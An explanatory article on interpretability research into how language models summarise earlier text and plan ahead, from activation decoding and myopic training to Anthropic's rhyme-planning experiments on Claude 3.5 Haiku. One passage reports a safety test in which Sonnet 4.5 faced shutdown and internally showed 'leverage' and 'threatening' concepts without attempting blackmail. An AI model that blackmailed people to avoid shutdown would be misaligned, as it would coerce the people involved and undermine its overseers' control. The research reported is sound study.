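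Training a model under the restriction from the start should make its summaries as good as possible. Chen and colleagues did this with a 160-million-parameter model and tested it on LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. Accuracy was 33.3 per cent with full attention and 26.7 per cent with attention to only the first few tokens and the latest 64. Adding the separators raised it to 29.0 per cent, recovering about a third of the loss. Keeping the separators and doubling the window of recent tokens to 128 brought it back to 33.2 per cent. At least at this small scale, access to more of the original text helped more than the summaries did.

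### How much one vector can carry

Lack of room doesn't explain these losses. By the earlier arithmetic, a residual stream vector has far more capacity than a sentence needs. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* that a real model can use a good part of that capacity. They froze a language model, placed one adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned the vector separately for each text until the model reproduced that text.

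Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce passages of up to 1,568 tokens from novels with more than 99 per cent of the tokens correct, given the correct preceding tokens at each step. It did equally well on fan fiction published after October 2024, which rules out memorised training data as the explanation. For random words the limit was 792 tokens. The two limits differ because the model can predict much of a novel without help, so the vector has less to supply per token. To allow for this, Kuratov and colleagues measured how far the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the whole text:

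information gain = H(text) − H(text | vector)

where H is the number of bits the model needs to encode the text. The gain was about 4,900 bits for novels and 4,500 for random words, so a vector carries a roughly fixed amount of information whatever the text. For Llama-3.1-8B this is about 7 per cent of the 65,536 bits that the vector's numbers occupy.

However, a model reading a sentence doesn't run a separate optimisation to pack the words into one position. Kuratov and colleagues note that systems with a trained encoder typically compress no more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss. Their random-word result also shows that the vector stores exact word sequences. As with SONAR's repetition training, recovering the words isn't evidence that the vector represents their meaning.

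### Turning an activation into a description

Finding out what models ordinarily keep in a vector requires a tool that can reveal contents nobody thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built one from two language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with an activation h from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model under study. The first language model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of h. The researchers train the pair to make ĥ as close to h as possible.

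They measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is an average over many texts. Always guessing h̄ would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Before the main training, both models learn from text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and this alone gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. After training, the autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. A few paragraphs of English can therefore capture most of the variation in an activation, but between 20 and 40 per cent escapes. There is no simple conversion from these percentages to a share of the sentence's meaning.

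The descriptions also contain plausible but false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a reference to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many of the descriptions' claims against the original texts and found that broad statements about the theme were right more often than names, quotations and other details. False claims were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning, even though the reconstructions had improved.

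The training goal rewards any text that lets the reconstructor recover h, whether or not the text is true, so the two models could in principle have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, and the reconstruction scores fell only slightly. On average, deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one. So the descriptions convey real information through their ordinary meaning, but a reader can't trust any particular detail.

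This pattern would be expected if activations kept the gist of a text but lost its details. It would also appear if the details were present but the verbaliser described them badly. The autoencoder results can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Concepts a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), a second Anthropic team, used a more direct mathematical tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the concepts a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it was about to. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once, including speech and deliberate reasoning.

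Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ would alter the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones. They average this effect over positions and a thousand texts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies an activation by J(ℓ), then applies the model's usual conversion from the final layer to token probabilities. The result ranks words by how strongly the activation would tend to make the model produce them across many contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

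The lens also gives each word a direction in the activations, which researchers can use to intervene on the model. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly an activation pointed along the directions for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On Sonnet 4.5, the swap produced the matching answer for 70 per cent of 50 prompts that, like this one, had an unspoken intermediate step. So the model uses at least some of what the lens shows.

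Only a few such concepts fit at once, typically about 25 active word directions, which account for at most a tenth of the variation in an activation. To see how text already read is represented in this space, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far appeared anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet, so the lens was evidently picking up the category. When the list moved to a new category, words from the old category disappeared within a few tokens.

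At a comma, the lens mainly shows the topic of the list and a few recent items. It can only show concepts that correspond to single tokens, and most of the activation lies outside what it reads, so a fuller record could exist in a form it misses.

### Whether later tokens use the summary or the words

Gurnee and colleagues also tested which tasks depend on these readable concepts. They gave the model passages in an unnamed language, such as Spanish, and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" at the positions of the question that followed. When the question asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the swap changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, and it could still detect whether the passage contained an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the language's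 name appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, but the model relied on it only for questions about the language or facts that follow from it.

The model must have used something else to continue the text. It could have used the Spanish words themselves or another summary that the lens can't detect, but the experiment doesn't show which.

A broader intervention suggests that the model relies on the original words, at least for some tasks. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for tokens that the model was likely to write next. Sonnet 4.5 could still answer questions by copying a phrase from a passage almost as well as before, but it summarised much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5. In ordinary text, most predictions stayed the same, and the ones that changed tended to depend on a general understanding of the context, such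 as the topic of a clinical paper. This is roughly what one would expect if the model went back to the original words for exact content and used compact concepts to track what the text was about.

These results and the punctuation experiments support a modest version of the compression claim. Models form summaries of earlier text, and later tokens use them. The summaries hold information such as topic, language, sentiment and short facts, and they are spread over many positions. The model can still attend to the original words, and often seems to. The SepLLM results suggest that summaries matter most for distant text. None of these experiments shows a recent model replacing a sentence it has just processed with a single vector that holds the sentence's whole meaning.

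### Two rhymes not yet written

Both of Anthropic's tools sometimes produce words the model hasn't written yet, but this alone is poor evidence of a plan. The autoencoder's training began with summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked what features a language model would use to predict the next text, so the autoencoder's descriptions tend to discuss what comes next. The lens can show a concept the model never acts on. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and intended to shut the model down. Before the model replied, the lens showed "leverage" and "threatening", yet the unmodified model never attempted blackmail in 180 replies to prompts from this test.

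Each team therefore tried to change a rhyme by intervening. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which it completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the second line, the autoencoder's description already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two outputs, Δ, gave them a steering vector, which they added at the line break only:

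h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

With α at 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were garbled.

This shows that a change at the line break can affect a word at the end of the next line, but it is weaker evidence that the model had a plan there and swapped it for another. Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the intervention forced in a word that broke the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the vector may simply have made "mouse" more likely in general. When they replaced the whole activation with the reconstructed one, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement worked consistently on Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

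Gurnee and colleagues used the line "The soldier marched into the night," which Sonnet 4.5 followed with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When they swapped the directions for "fight" and "light", the ending became "morning light". This time the rhyme survived and the adjective changed to suit the new noun, as expected from backward planning. However, they made the swap at every position, so the altered signal was present when the model chose "morning", and the result doesn't show that a state at the start of the line was responsible. They also report a change only in the last two words, and "Prepared to face the" fits either ending.

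## Training a model that cannot prepare for later tokens

In both rhyme experiments, editing the activations changed a word later in the line. It isn't obvious why training would produce activations with effects that far ahead, since a language model's training score depends only on how well it predicts each next token. The explanation is that training adds up the scores for a whole text before it adjusts the model. For a text with n predictions, the total loss is

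L = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

where ℓⱼ is the penalty at position j, which grows as the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually comes next. Training changes the model's weights in the direction that reduces L. It finds that direction from the gradient, ∇L, which records how L responds to a small change in each weight.

The model uses the same weights at every position, so Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, split the gradient according to where the weights do their work:

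∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇ᵢℓⱼ

The term ∇ᵢℓⱼ measures how the loss at position j changes when the weights change only in the computation at position i. If j equals i, training on this term improves the next-token prediction at i. If j is later than i, training on it changes the computation at i to reduce the error at j. This gradient reaches i through the activations at i that later positions use.

Next-token training rewards preparation for later tokens. Suppose a training text contains a question about night-hunting birds, followed by "An owl hunts at night." The model predicts "owl" at the position of "An", where it can also attend to the keys and values stored at the question mark. If it gives "owl" a low probability, part of the gradient changes the weights so that the activations at the question mark become more useful for predicting "owl".

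Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why activations at one position might help at a later one. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful at later positions, even if it is irrelevant to the next token. With breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token are also the most useful at later positions, so the model computes nothing extra for them.

### Cutting the gradient

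To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained models without the gradient terms that carry the loss at one position back to the computation at earlier positions. Each position could still read earlier activations, and the model could still learn how best to read them, but training treated those activations as fixed numbers. This method, which they call myopic training, removes the incentive to pre-cache but leaves breadcrumbs in place. The myopia gap, the loss of the myopic model minus that of an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching helps.

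They first built a task that rewards pre-caching heavily. At each step n, the model receives a random number xₙ and the result of a weighted coin flip, zₙ, which is 1 with probability p. It has to output

yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1

A two-layer transformer can solve this task by computing sin(10xₙ) at every position in its first layer and adding up the ten previous values in its second. The sine computed at each position doesn't help with the output at that position. Without the stored values, the model would have to compute ten sines at once from the raw numbers.

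Ordinary models had losses between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p. Myopic models had losses between 0.97 and 1.26, and a model that always outputs zero would have a loss of 1.26. With p at 0.01, there is about a 90 per cent chance that none of the next ten steps needs a given sine, yet the ordinary model learned to store the sines. A linear probe could read sin(10xₙ) after the first layer. The probe could not have computed this value from xₙ itself, because sin(10xₙ) and xₙ have almost no linear relationship.

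The effect was much smaller in ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| ordinary | 3.28 |
| myopic | 3.40 |
| no access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, while removing access to earlier positions altogether raises the loss by 2.05. The myopic model therefore keeps about 94 per cent of the benefit of context without any training to prepare for later tokens. It did slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text and fell behind as the text grew longer. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to use the ordinary model's stored activations but improve only its own next-token predictions. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens makes the ordinary model only very slightly less accurate at predicting the next one.

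Wu and colleagues then tested the Pythia family of open models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size. They take this as a sign that larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones can't. However, these models had already been through ordinary pre-training, which the experiment only continued, with or without the extra gradient terms. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the models had to unlearn pre-caching in a fairly short run.

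Arithmetic depended on preparation far more than prose did. When GPT-2 was trained to multiply, the ordinary model got 99 per cent of problems with a four-digit and an eight-digit number exactly right, and the myopic model got 26 per cent. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped the ordinary model, probably because it used those positions for intermediate calculations, but hurt the myopic one.

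### What the gap has to do with planning

A model can have a large myopia gap without planning upcoming text. In the sine task, the stored values describe inputs the model has already read. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, point out that many computations needing two rounds of attention depend on pre-caching. In one of their tasks, a model had to find which token had most often followed "A". The natural solution is for the first layer to mark every position that comes after an "A", and for the second to collect the tokens at those positions. The marks don't help predict the next token at the positions where the model makes them, and myopic models failed to learn the task. Making these marks is pre-caching, but they only record which tokens already in the text followed an "A".

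A small gap doesn't rule out planning either. If representing "owl" helps a model choose "An", the representation improves the next prediction, so myopic training would still reward it. Hanna and Ameisen observe that work like Wu and colleagues' focuses on representations that don't help predict the next token, which leaves out cases like this one.

Rofin and colleagues found a larger gap in tiny models they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The myopic models had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary ones. That gap of 0.76 is more than six times what Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the training data differ, but pre-caching clearly isn't confined to large models. Pre-caching wasn't needed for simple grammar, since probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about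 equally well from both kinds of model.

Rofin and colleagues add another explanation, which they call circuit sharing, for features that seem to have no immediate use. The model applies the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns for one position will also appear at positions where it is useless. A probe might therefore find information about later text at an early position even if training never rewarded the model for having it there.

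They also tested whether pre-caching explains why tools can often read upcoming tokens from activations. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, they deleted individual features at one position and compared the effects on later predictions:

Q = total change in predictions after the next token / change in the prediction of the next token

A feature with a high Q matters mostly for later tokens. Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the activations at one position. If pre-caching made those tokens readable, the map should have relied on high-Q features, but it relied on them less than on others. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about typical text, where planning may be rare, but weaker evidence about rhymes. The features with extreme values of Q also often concerned code or formal structure, which can influence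 later text without specifying any particular token.

### Learning from correct answers

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that next-token training can fail to teach planning even when a task requires it. During training, a model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. This is called teacher forcing. Their main example is a path-finding puzzle on a graph with several arms, such as:

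5 → 88 → 3 → 64 → 19

5 → 12 → 40 → 7 → 31

The prompt lists the connections in random order and then gives the start, 5, and the goal, 19. The correct answer is 5, 88, 3, 64, 19. The only difficult choice is the first step, from 5 to either 88 or 12. Working backwards from 19 makes it easy, because only 64 leads to 19, only 3 leads to 64, and only 88 leads to 3.

With teacher forcing, the model's input already includes 88 when it has to predict 3, so it can look up the connection that starts at 88. It can predict 64 and 19 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the loss on those tokens is close to zero, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient at earlier positions.

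The model then has to learn the backward search from its errors on 88 alone, with no partial credit for tracing most of the path correctly. A single mistake along the path will probably make it output the wrong node. With c possible operations at each of l steps, training may have to search through as many as cˡ combinations to find the right one.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 puzzles and tested them on new puzzles of the same shape. These are the percentages of complete paths that GPT-2 Large got right:

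| Puzzle | Random choice of arm | Teacher forcing | Answer hidden | Answer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5-node path | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5-node path | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5-node path | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5-node path | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20-node path | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With teacher forcing, the model did no better than chance. When the researchers supplied a random first node, it followed that arm to the end almost every time, whether or not the arm led to the goal. Training it to predict only the first node didn't work either, which suggests it needs to learn from the rest of the path.

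In the "answer hidden" condition, identical placeholders replaced the answer tokens in the input, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph. To get the first node right, it must have worked out the path internally before writing anything. During training, its accuracy rose first on the later nodes, as expected if it was learning to work backwards. However, this method failed on the larger puzzles and almost always failed for smaller models trained from scratch. Reversing the order of the answer was more reliable because it removed the need to plan.

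Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem affects fiction. In their example, Bob betrays his friend Alex and later turns out to have been a double agent. A writer must decide that Bob is a double agent before writing the betrayal. During training, a model predicts the resolution with the betrayal and the confession already in its context, so it can learn to do this without learning that the resolution explains the earlier events. Bachmann and Nagarajan expect such a model to invent arbitrary twists and then force an explanation. They haven't tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

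There is reason to doubt that the result extends far beyond this puzzle, which is unusual in that the correct earlier tokens make every later one trivial to predict. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a tree that branches at every step, where the shortcut doesn't work, and found that next-token training improved with more data and larger models. On another path-finding task, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found considerable information about later tokens even in models with ordinary next-token training.

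Teacher forcing may still weaken the pressure to plan in ordinary text. If a model predicts "A" where the text has "An owl", training penalizes that token but then supplies "An", so the mistake has no further consequences. Hanna and Ameisen conjecture that on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones, creates more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own poor choices. They also suggest that models learn planning late because it requires them to represent a goal and to learn, separately for different tasks, how to work back from it. This would fit their finding that planning in the Qwen-3 models increases with size.

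### Rewarding predictions further ahead

Another way to encourage planning is to change what each position has to predict. In multi-token prediction, which *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) introduced in its current form, a model has k output heads that predict the next k tokens. The loss at position t becomes

ℓₜ = −(1/k) Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), for m = 1 to k

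Information about a token three places ahead now improves the position's own score, so even myopic training would reward it.

Huang and colleagues found that, with 500,000 training examples, models trained to predict just one extra token reached 100 per cent accuracy on the two-arm puzzle, while models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50 per cent. The models all wrote their answers one token at a time, so the difference came from training. On 3-SAT, which asks for true or false values that satisfy a set of logical constraints, accuracy rose from 10.4 per cent with next-token training to 87.5 per cent with seven-token prediction. On Countdown, which asks for a way to combine given numbers to reach a target, it rose only from 60.3 to 64.9 per cent.

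Huang and colleagues explain the puzzle result mathematically for a simplified two-layer transformer and paths of three nodes. The extra head has to predict the goal, which trains the first layer to attend to it. The second layer can then find the node that leads to the goal. Next-token training mixes the training signals for the two layers, which makes this solution harder to learn. They saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer on larger puzzles.

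The benefits for general language are less clear. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models*, 7-billion-parameter models trained to predict two tokens did no better than ordinary ones on multiple-choice language tasks, and those trained to predict four did slightly worse. Both did somewhat better at summarising. DeepSeek-V3 also uses multi-token prediction, but *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) describes the purpose as more efficient text generation, so its use there isn't evidence of planning. That paper's method trains a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens, which *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes as a simpler task than predicting the tokens themselves.

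Some training objectives come closer to teaching a model a sentence-level plan. In *Future Token Prediction* (2024), the model produces one vector at each position, and a small decoder has to generate the next eight tokens from it. These vectors changed smoothly along a text except where the text was hard to predict. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (2025), Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues train an extra head to predict a summary of the text further ahead. The summary can be a bag of words, which records the words that appear but not their order, or a representation from a second model that reads the text in reverse.

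Mahajan and colleagues report that models with 3 and 8 billion parameters do better in mathematics, reasoning and coding when trained to predict a summary of later text than when trained with next-token or multi-token prediction. Predicting a summary still doesn't require a model to choose what it will write. The best prediction of a bag of words mixes many possible continuations, like the averaged sentence vectors in the first Large Concept Model, so it may describe the likely topic well without specifying any one sentence.

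## Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence that a working chat model plans ahead comes from rhyming poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released by Anthropic in October 2024. They asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reused the same first line on Opus 4.6.

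The second line has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense after a line about a carrot. Haiku could have improvised, writing one word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end, when there might be none that fit the words already written. Alternatively, it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line leading to it. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers expected improvisation and had set out to show that the model didn't plan. The result surprised them, which makes wishful interpretation somewhat less likely, although they had not preregistered a prediction.

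### Replacing neurons with features

The individual neurons in a model's feed-forward networks usually respond to several unrelated things, so a list of the active ones is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). A transcoder is a second network that imitates the feed-forward networks using a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time.

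Each feature belongs to one layer and reads the residual stream x there. The activations of all the features in layer ℓ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where W_enc(ℓ) is a matrix of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A feature can contribute to the feed-forward output of its own layer and of every later layer, hence "cross-layer". The transcoder's estimate of the output at layer ℓ adds up these contributions:

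ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Training brings ŷ(ℓ) as close as possible to the real output at every layer, while a penalty keeps the number of active features small. As a result, many features each respond to a single recognisable concept. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, so it captured most of what the feed-forward networks did but missed a substantial part.

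Researchers label a feature by looking at text that activates it. The labels are approximate, and several features often share a label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. "The rabbit feature" is therefore usually shorthand for a group of features that the researchers put together by hand.

### Tracing one word back through the model

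An attribution graph maps how features contributed to a single output token on a single prompt. To build one, the researchers run the model on the prompt and replace its feed-forward networks with the transcoder's features. They add the transcoder's errors back as fixed quantities and hold the attention weights at their values from the original run, so the modified model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

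Fixing these quantities makes the arithmetic simple. The input to each feature becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The contribution of a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is how much each unit of it adds to the target's input on this prompt. To take invented numbers, if a "rabbit" feature at one position has an activation of 4, and each unit adds 0.5 to the input of a feature further on, the graph draws an edge of strength 2 between them.

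Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and in 2025 Anthropic estimated that interpreting them takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

The modified model may compute the right output differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by changing features in Haiku itself.

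### Two candidates at the newline

In a graph traced back from "rabbit", important parts of the path ran through the newline token between the two lines. If Haiku had improvised, the graph should have shown information about rhyme and meaning coming together just before "rabbit". Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" or "et". These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features then fed into features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit" as the next token. Other groups of features promoted parts of a possible rhyme, such as the "ab" sound in "grab".

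Although two active candidates don't amount to a decision, Lindsey and colleagues regard them as a sign of planning because the model seems to be considering alternatives instead of merely predicting its own output. But a model that was unsure how the line would end might also represent both words, so the argument for planning rests mainly on what happened when the researchers altered these features.

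### Changing the ending

In the simplest intervention, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activation. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the original ending of the line as "like a starving rabbit" and the new one as "a powerful habit". This result is informative because the researchers did not supply the new word. "Habit" was already active at the newline as the other candidate, and the model used it when they weakened "rabbit". The new line still made sense and rhymed.

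They also injected "green", a word unrelated to the couplet, using a feature that had played the same planning role in a separate poem. The feature responds to "green" in many contexts, including misspellings. When they activated it at the newline, Haiku wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The signal at the newline can therefore determine the last word even when that word breaks the rhyme.

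Lindsey and colleagues tested this more widely by injecting "rabbit" and "green" features on a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. Seventy per cent of 25 isn't a whole number, so the figure probably covers both injections, or about 35 lines out of 50. Few of these poems would have ended in "rabbit" or "green" by chance, so the effect is large. The count may be slightly too high, though, because one of the successes they print is a "rabbit" injection that produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which doesn't end in "rabbit". This example suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word.

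Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the position of the intervention mattered. Using the carrot couplet again, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token at a time, then measured how likely Haiku was to end the line with a different word. Only the intervention at the newline had any effect. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so suppressing them at other tokens could not change anything, and only the injection is informative here. If the "green" feature made "green" more likely wherever it was active, injecting it at other tokens should have worked too.

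In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) separates three claims within this result: that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the newline before the line, and that features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim alone would be compatible with improvisation, because the one effective position could be just before the rhyme, where the intervention might influence a choice the model makes at the last moment. Lindsey and colleagues report evidence for all three claims in Haiku.

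Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed Haiku's last word to "mouse" by intervening at the newline, without using the transcoder. Their result adds some support, because two such different tools are unlikely to both point to the newline by mistake.

### Writing towards the rhyme

These results meet Hanna and Ameisen's test for forward planning, since "rabbit" is the seventh word after the newline. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues built a second attribution graph for "like", the fourth word of the line. The same "rabbit" features were active there and promoted a group of features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku replaced the comparison with wording that suited "habit". The adjective also changed from "starving" to "powerful", since a habit can hardly be starving.

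They then had the model regenerate the whole second line 500 times under each intervention to estimate how often each final word appeared. The structure of the line changed to suit the new ending. One poem in the wider sample began "Boxes of books, a reader's delight". The next line described stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit" when they injected "rabbit", and shelves of stories, "vibrant and green", when they injected "green".

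For the carrot couplet, this is good evidence of backward planning. "Like" comes well after the newline, so the change can't simply be a direct effect on the first word, and the researchers made a specific prediction from the graph before testing it. The evidence from the other 25 poems is less complete. The 70 per cent figure counts only final words, and the printed examples are selected successes, so there is no estimate of how often the earlier words adapted.

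A change of topic could also explain some of these lines. Activating the concept of a rabbit might make the whole line about rabbits, and "hop" would then appear because it fits the topic, whether or not the model was working back from its last word. But a change of topic alone should often have put "rabbit" or "green" in the middle of the line instead of at the end. It also doesn't explain the switch to "a powerful habit", where the phrasing changed along with the rhyme. In the injection examples, though, topic and planning may both have shaped the line.

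*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* proposes a stricter definition of planning, under which the early representation must influence every token leading up to the planned word. The Haiku experiments don't establish this. "His hunger was" could lead to "a powerful habit" as easily as to "a starving rabbit", so the plan may not have influenced those three words.

### How often Haiku plans

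Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They give two possible reasons: the transcoder may lack features for some of the words, or Haiku may sometimes write without planning. These explanations have very different implications, but the study's results aren't enough to distinguish them.

The 70 per cent success rate shows that Haiku can often use a planned word that researchers inject, but not that it had already chosen its own word in those poems before they intervened.

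Lindsey and colleagues also say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that the published cases are a biased sample of successes. They describe these cases as existence proofs, so the poem shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but not how much of its ordinary writing involves anything similar.

### What the graphs leave out

Holding the attention weights fixed makes the graph's arithmetic possible, but leaves out much of what attention does. The graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after another "Aunt". Haiku correctly predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". But it omits the important step, in which attention finds that word because it followed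 the first "Aunt".

The rabbit graph has the same gap. It shows the newline contributing to the last word but doesn't explain why the later position attends to the newline. That attention may be part of how Haiku delays "rabbit" until the line is ready to end, which any complete account of the plan would have to explain. Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention fixed when they test their graphs by intervening, so those tests can't show whether changing a feature would alter where the model attends. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for adding explanations of attention to the graphs.

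The graph also doesn't explain the transcoder's errors, which appear as contributions with no inputs of their own and no readable meaning. Part of the reason Haiku chose "rabbit" could lie in these errors. By default, the graph omits features that are inactive because something has suppressed them, so if the features for another rhyme were suppressed, the graph might not show them.

The way the interventions were chosen and reported makes it harder to say how much the "rabbit" features contribute at their ordinary strength. Jacopin points out that the poem study gives no numerical steering strengths and no baseline probabilities. In another experiment in the same paper, which changed a request for a word's opposite into one for a synonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to use six times the feature's natural activation, a strength they call unnatural. Ameisen and colleagues say they typically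 try interventions at many layers and use the layer with the largest effect.

### A result from one laboratory

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same system, because the company has released neither Haiku's weights nor the 30-million-feature transcoder. An earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), said the finding would remain a single-lab observation until others reproduced it with independently trained models and independently built tools. The later experiment with "mouse" also came from Anthropic, so it isn't an independent reproduction.

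About two months after the poem study appeared, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for applying the study's method, attribution graphs, to popular open-weights models. Other researchers have since looked for planned rhymes in such models, with mixed results.

### One word is much less than a sentence

Even if every detail of the Haiku result holds, it shows planning only for the last word of the line. The features at the newline represented possible last words. None of the evidence shows that "hunger" or "starving" was also represented there. Haiku could have chosen both words while writing the line, using the carrot in the previous line and the planned ending "rabbit".

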